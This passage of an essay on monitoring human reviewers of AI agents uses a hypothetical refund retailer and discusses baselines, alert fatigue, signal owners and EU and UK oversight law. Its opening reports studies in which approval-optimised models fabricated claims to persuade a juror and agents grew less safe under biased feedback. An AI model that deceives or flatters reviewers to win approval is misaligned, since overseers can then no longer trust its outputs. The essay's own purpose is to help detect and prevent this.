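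The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. But the original experiment had faults similar to those of a deployment in which reviewers see only the agent's summary. A refund employee who can't open the photographs can't tell whether the agent described the damage accurately, so they may reward any convincing account. The corrected experiment suggests that approval is much better to learn from when reviewers can see the evidence.

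In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials. The only substantial reward was for making another model, acting as a juror, more convinced that the defendant should be convicted. Against an initially sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication was more common against the sceptical juror than against a neutral one, so stricter reviewers may not solve the problem if training still rewards approval. Penalising misleading tactics helped, especially when combined with guidance on acceptable ones and some honest examples. The juror was a model, so people might have reacted differently.

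Persuasiveness and accuracy can also conflict outside this kind of training set-up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the changes that made AI systems more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) gave agents memories containing misleading information and measured how often they behaved unsafely over three rounds. With biased user feedback, the rate rose from 71.6% to 84.9% and then 87.8%. Without biased feedback, the rates were 75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1%. *MemEvoBench* biased the feedback deliberately, so it shows that bad feedback can make agents less safe, but not whether tired reviewers give such feedback. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining a model on data shaped by its own earlier outputs could make it more useful while amplifying its biases.

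None of these experiments tests the whole loop, in which reviewers get tired, the agent is trained on their approvals, and its output then makes the next reviewers less careful. The argument is plausible, and there is reasonable evidence that optimising for approval can reward misleading output. We don't know how often this happens in deployed agents or whether it gets worse with each round.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against independent measures of how well people review. The retailer can do this with audits and seeded errors, and should choose between prompts by how many adjudicated errors get past review. Developers may also be able to make models less dependent on weak approvals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labelled training examples with how strict the evaluator was, then asked the model to behave as if a strict evaluator were judging it. On average,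 this reduced the model's rate of wrongly agreeing with users from 47.9% to 21.6%, but three of the nine training runs failed to overcome its tendency to agree.

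## Who must act on these signals, and when?

A deployer should decide in advance which changes in its figures require action and who must take it. Otherwise, every manager who sees a falling catch rate may assume that somebody else is dealing with it. Practitioners raised this concern in workshops on AI monitoring that Rao and colleagues ran for the US government in 2025. They asked who could act on a problem once somebody had found it, and said the plan for responding to an anomaly was unclear.

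### Baselines and sustained changes

A trigger is a change large enough that somebody has to investigate it. To set one, a deployer needs a baseline, the normal range of the measure. The refund retailer should have a separate baseline for each claim type and risk level, because employees might normally spend 20 seconds on a late delivery and three minutes on a suspected fraud. With a single baseline, a rush of late deliveries in December would look like careless reviewing. Each new model or prompt also needs its own baseline.

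A fixed target, such as overriding at least 3% of proposals, is a poor trigger for action because employees can meet it by rejecting good proposals, an example of Goodhart's law.

Triggers also have to allow for chance. Suppose the retailer tracks four measures every week for three types of claim in two offices, which makes 24 figures a week, or 1,248 a year. If each figure has a 5% chance of leaving its normal range when nothing has changed, managers will investigate about 62 false alarms a year and may soon start ignoring alarms altogether. If they investigate only when a figure is out of range in the same direction two weeks in a row, they can expect only one or two false alarms a year. The true number would be somewhat higher, because one cause, such as an experienced employee taking two weeks off, can affect both weeks.

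Some failures happen too fast for this. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a large American retailer whose AI system sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours because of a mistake in its instructions. At an electronics company, a similar mistake put one of its main products on sale at an 85% discount for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it. Both stories come from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, but the failures are plausible. A deployer therefore needs some triggers that respond to a single event. The retailer could automatically stop payments if the agent tries to refund more than a customer paid, or makes ten times the usual number of payments in an hour.

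Signals are easier to interpret together. If employees' review time falls but their catch rate holds steady, they may just have become quicker at easy claims. If both fall, they are probably checking less carefully. If only the catch rate falls, the agent's errors may have become harder to see, and telling employees to slow down would not help much.

The retailer can measure review time every day, but it may need a quarter to plant enough errors in one type of claim to measure the catch rate reliably. If review time in a queue falls and stays low, the retailer could therefore plant more errors and audit more accepted claims there straight away.

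### A proposed definition of alert fatigue

Hospitals have worried about alert fatigue for decades without agreeing on how to detect it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Only one stated how it measured fatigue, and it used the number of alerts. Ten covered override rates, but only three covered whether the overrides were appropriate. Most of this literature therefore can't show whether prescribers override alerts out of fatigue or because the alerts are bad.

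Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall from baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after accounting for other influences on how people respond. Appropriate responses include overriding an irrelevant alert and accepting an important one. The fall must be sustained because a temporary cause, such as a seasonal rise in workload, can also make people respond badly.

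This is a much better definition than a high override rate, but nobody has tested it, and it doesn't specify how large the fall must be or how long it must last. Ray and colleagues suggest testing it by checking whether such falls go together with many alerts, irrelevant alerts or signs of mental overload.

They also suggest a way to tell fatigue from a problem with one kind of alert. Tired people should override all kinds of alert at similarly high rates. In one study they cite, drug-interaction alerts had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Prescribers may have been underestimating those alerts, in which case showing an interaction's severity more clearly might work better than showing fewer alerts. The retailer should likewise look at workload if refund employees start missing more errors in every type of claim, but at the fraud guideline and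 the evidence on screen if they miss more only in fraud claims.

The definition needs two changes before a deployer can use it for an agent that is usually right. When errors are rare, the rate of appropriate responses barely changes even if employees miss many more of them. In deployment A, where the agent makes 300 errors in 10,000 claims, employees respond appropriately to 99.4% of proposals. If their catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, they would miss five times as many errors, but the rate of appropriate responses would fall only to 98.2%. The retailer should therefore track the catch rate and the false override rate separately.

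A trigger based on a fall from a baseline also can't detect reviewers who never checked properly. Employees in deployment B catch 10% of errors, and they could stay at that rate for years without setting it off. Before the retailer adopts a baseline, it has to decide whether it can accept the errors that reviewers miss at that level.

### Who owns each signal

The person responsible for a signal needs the power to act on it. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)* recommends a named owner for each important AI workflow, with authority to change or suspend it. Donna Wilczek of the invoicing company Basware says in the article that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." The article relies mostly on the opinions of people who sell business software, but its advice is sensible, because an owner without authority can only pass the problem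 on.

Passi and Singh recommend that a deployer specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access to other systems, make it redo its work, or escalate a concern. They also recommend that the deployer define in advance what counts as an incident, and obtain a right to the vendor's incident records before adopting the agent.

The retailer might assign its signals like this:

| Pattern | First check | Owner |
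|---|---|---|
| Review time and catch rate both fall | Workload and length of the queue | Operations manager |
| Catch rate falls but review time doesn't | Whether the agent's errors have become harder to see | Owner of the agent |
| Override rate falls after an update | An audit of claims accepted under the new version | Owner of the agent |
| Override rate rises and override accuracy falls | Recent changes to the guideline | Policy manager |
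| More eligible claims have no agent record | Outages, then interviews with staff | Team leader |
| An employee has broader permissions than the retailer authorised | Who granted them, and what the agent did with them | Security team |
| One action does serious harm, or nearly does | Stop that type of action, then find the customers affected | Duty manager with power to stop the agent |

The owner of the agent should not also run the audits, because they have an interest in finding that it works well.

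### What NIST found about monitoring people

A deployer won't find many published baselines to compare itself with. NIST AI 800-4, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report by Rao and colleagues, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides AI monitoring into six categories and lists the most gaps and barriers for human factors, the category that covers how people and the system interact. Human factors also took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published literature, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have neglected the topic.

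More research is needed on feedback loops between people and AI systems, including how people change their behaviour as they use a system. Organisations also collect telemetry, the data that software automatically records about its own use, but don't examine it closely enough. Asking users directly is not an easy substitute, since participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

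The evidence for some of these gaps is thin. The point about telemetry rests on a remark at a workshop, which the organisers recorded only in notes. The literature search stopped in June 2025, so it missed the many later studies of how people supervise coding agents. NIST AI 800-4 is good evidence that practitioners feel they lack guidance, but weaker evidence of how much research exists now.

Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easiest to get. A retailer makes this mistake if it studies its override rate every week because it is already in the log, but never audits an accepted claim.

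### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, as well as safety components in some products. An agent that handles ordinary refunds is probably not high-risk.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a summary of these duties by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg. Under Article 14, the developer must enable people to oversee the system while it is in use, and to stop it or override its output. The oversight must suit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The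 deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, deployers will have to work out much of the detail themselves. Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act contains few technical specifications, and that it is still unclear when oversight is effective enough or how to apply the rules to more autonomous agents.

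The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. Refusing someone a loan is significant enough for Article 22 to apply, though refusing to refund a kettle probably isn't.

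A system can fall under Article 22 even when a person makes the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

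The ruling concerned a score that passed from one company to another, so it doesn't settle whether Article 22 applies when employees approve proposals from their own employer's agent. But a bank whose staff accept nearly every refusal an agent proposes should not assume that their approval keeps its decisions outside Article 22. The same uncertainty applies to public bodies whose staff hardly ever change a computer's rating, like the Polish job centres.

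In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that permit more automated decisions. People affected by a significant automated decision must still be able to contest it and have a person intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Under the UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and must weigh it alongside other information rather than apply it routinely.

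Green (2022) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that both EU and UK regulators have warned that a system's decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. Frequent agreement is a reasonable warning sign, but it is poor proof that people aren't meaningfully involved, because employees in deployment A accept 97% of proposals and still catch 90% of the errors. Audits and seeded errors would be better evidence of whether their involvement is meaningful.

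### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

Green reviewed 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that this approach has two flaws. First, people can't provide the oversight the rules require. They defer to automated advice, and when they override it, they are often wrong. Green finds that neither training nor explanations reliably solve this. Second, because of this, a government can make a questionable system look acceptable by promising that a person will check it, without making the system safer.

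Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness.

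Green proposes that the law require evidence that oversight works. Everyone would assume that a government agency's oversight didn't work until the agency showed otherwise. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one was appropriate and that people could oversee it. Developers would test the oversight in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The agency would then publish its case for public review and approval. After launch, it would monitor how people used the system, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

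Seeded errors and audits can provide such evidence, because they measure whether people detect and override wrong outputs. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list this among the ways to measure whether oversight is effective. The AI Act requires deployers to appoint competent overseers, but not to publish how many errors those overseers catch.

The first flaw Green describes seems overstated as a general rule. Much of the evidence concerns people who judge risk scores, and Green acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Green also argues that people can hardly check a system that is more accurate than they are. But a less accurate person can still catch the system's errors if they have information it lacks, such as a photograph the agent misread.

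Oversight therefore has to be tested case by case. Green's advice is right for deployment B, where employees catch only 10% of errors, and the retailer should improve the agent or stop using it. In deployment A, review prevents most of the harm.

Green also objects that good oversight does not make an unjust system acceptable, and evidence can't resolve this objection. If the retailer's policy denied customers refunds they were legally owed, employees who caught every departure from the policy would only enforce it more consistently. Green adds that effective oversight could even make such a system harder to oppose.

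### Blame without authority

Oversight rules can also shift blame to people who had little power to prevent a mistake. Green describes a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies that produced the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

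Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents could become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for a failure that others caused, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A refund employee with 63 seconds per claim could easily become one. Green would not excuse such employees from all responsibility, but would consider whether anyone could reasonably have done the job. Before the retailer disciplines an employee for a missed error, it should check whether they had enough time, could see the evidence and were allowed to reject the proposal.

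Business leaders disagree about who is responsible when AI makes a serious error. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents a survey on this question, which had more than 1,000 respondents according to Entrepreneur. About a quarter chose the employee using the AI, about a quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. About 10% chose the vendor, and about 10% were unsure.

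Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since one company may make its risk team responsible and another its line managers, and each would still have a clear rule. But other evidence suggests that many companies have no rule. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, quotes one of the survey's co-authors as saying that when he asked senior leaders about this, their most common answer was that they had never thought about it. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* reports that in a 2025 survey of 2,025 office workers by the software company Asana, a third did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI.

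The question matters because many companies rely on a person's approval. In the Wharton survey, 48% of managers said AI could do work that a person had to approve before it took effect, and another 35% used AI only for suggestions or drafts. Only 17% let it act on its own with monitoring or spot checks. At most of these companies, when something goes wrong, an employee will have accepted the AI's work and will be easy to blame.

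### Measuring reviewers fairly

Records that show a review process is failing can also be used to single out employees, but they usually contain too little data on each person to judge anyone fairly. Suppose all 40 refund employees are equally good and would catch 80% of errors in the long run. If each receives five seeded errors a year, about 13 of them will catch all five and two will catch two or fewer, just by chance. A manager who ranked them by these results would reward the 13 and might discipline the two, even though their skill is the same.

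The retailer should therefore base its triggers on team results and use individual results only to give each employee private feedback. It still needs individual records, because a team average could hide one person who uses a script to accept every claim. It could require a written reason and a second manager's approval before anyone looks up a named employee's records.

Removing names doesn't guarantee privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details can identify a user even in records without names. If only one person works on refunds on Sunday nights, anyone with the rota can tell whose approvals were recorded then. Reporting on broader groups protects people better but makes it harder to see where a problem lies.

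Employers also have legal duties to staff whom they monitor. Under the GDPR, an employer must assess the effects of monitoring that is likely to create a high risk for people and, where appropriate, seek the views of those people or their representatives. In Germany, works councils have a say in technology that can monitor employees. The AI Act will require employers to tell staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so a retailer that used AI to score its reviewers could face stricter duties for the scoring system than for the refund agent.

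Consulting employees has practical benefits too. They can tell the retailer that review times fell because a new screen loads faster, or that a trigger would penalize the team that handles the hardest claims. They are also more likely to report errors and workarounds if they have helped decide who sees the results and what managers may do with them.
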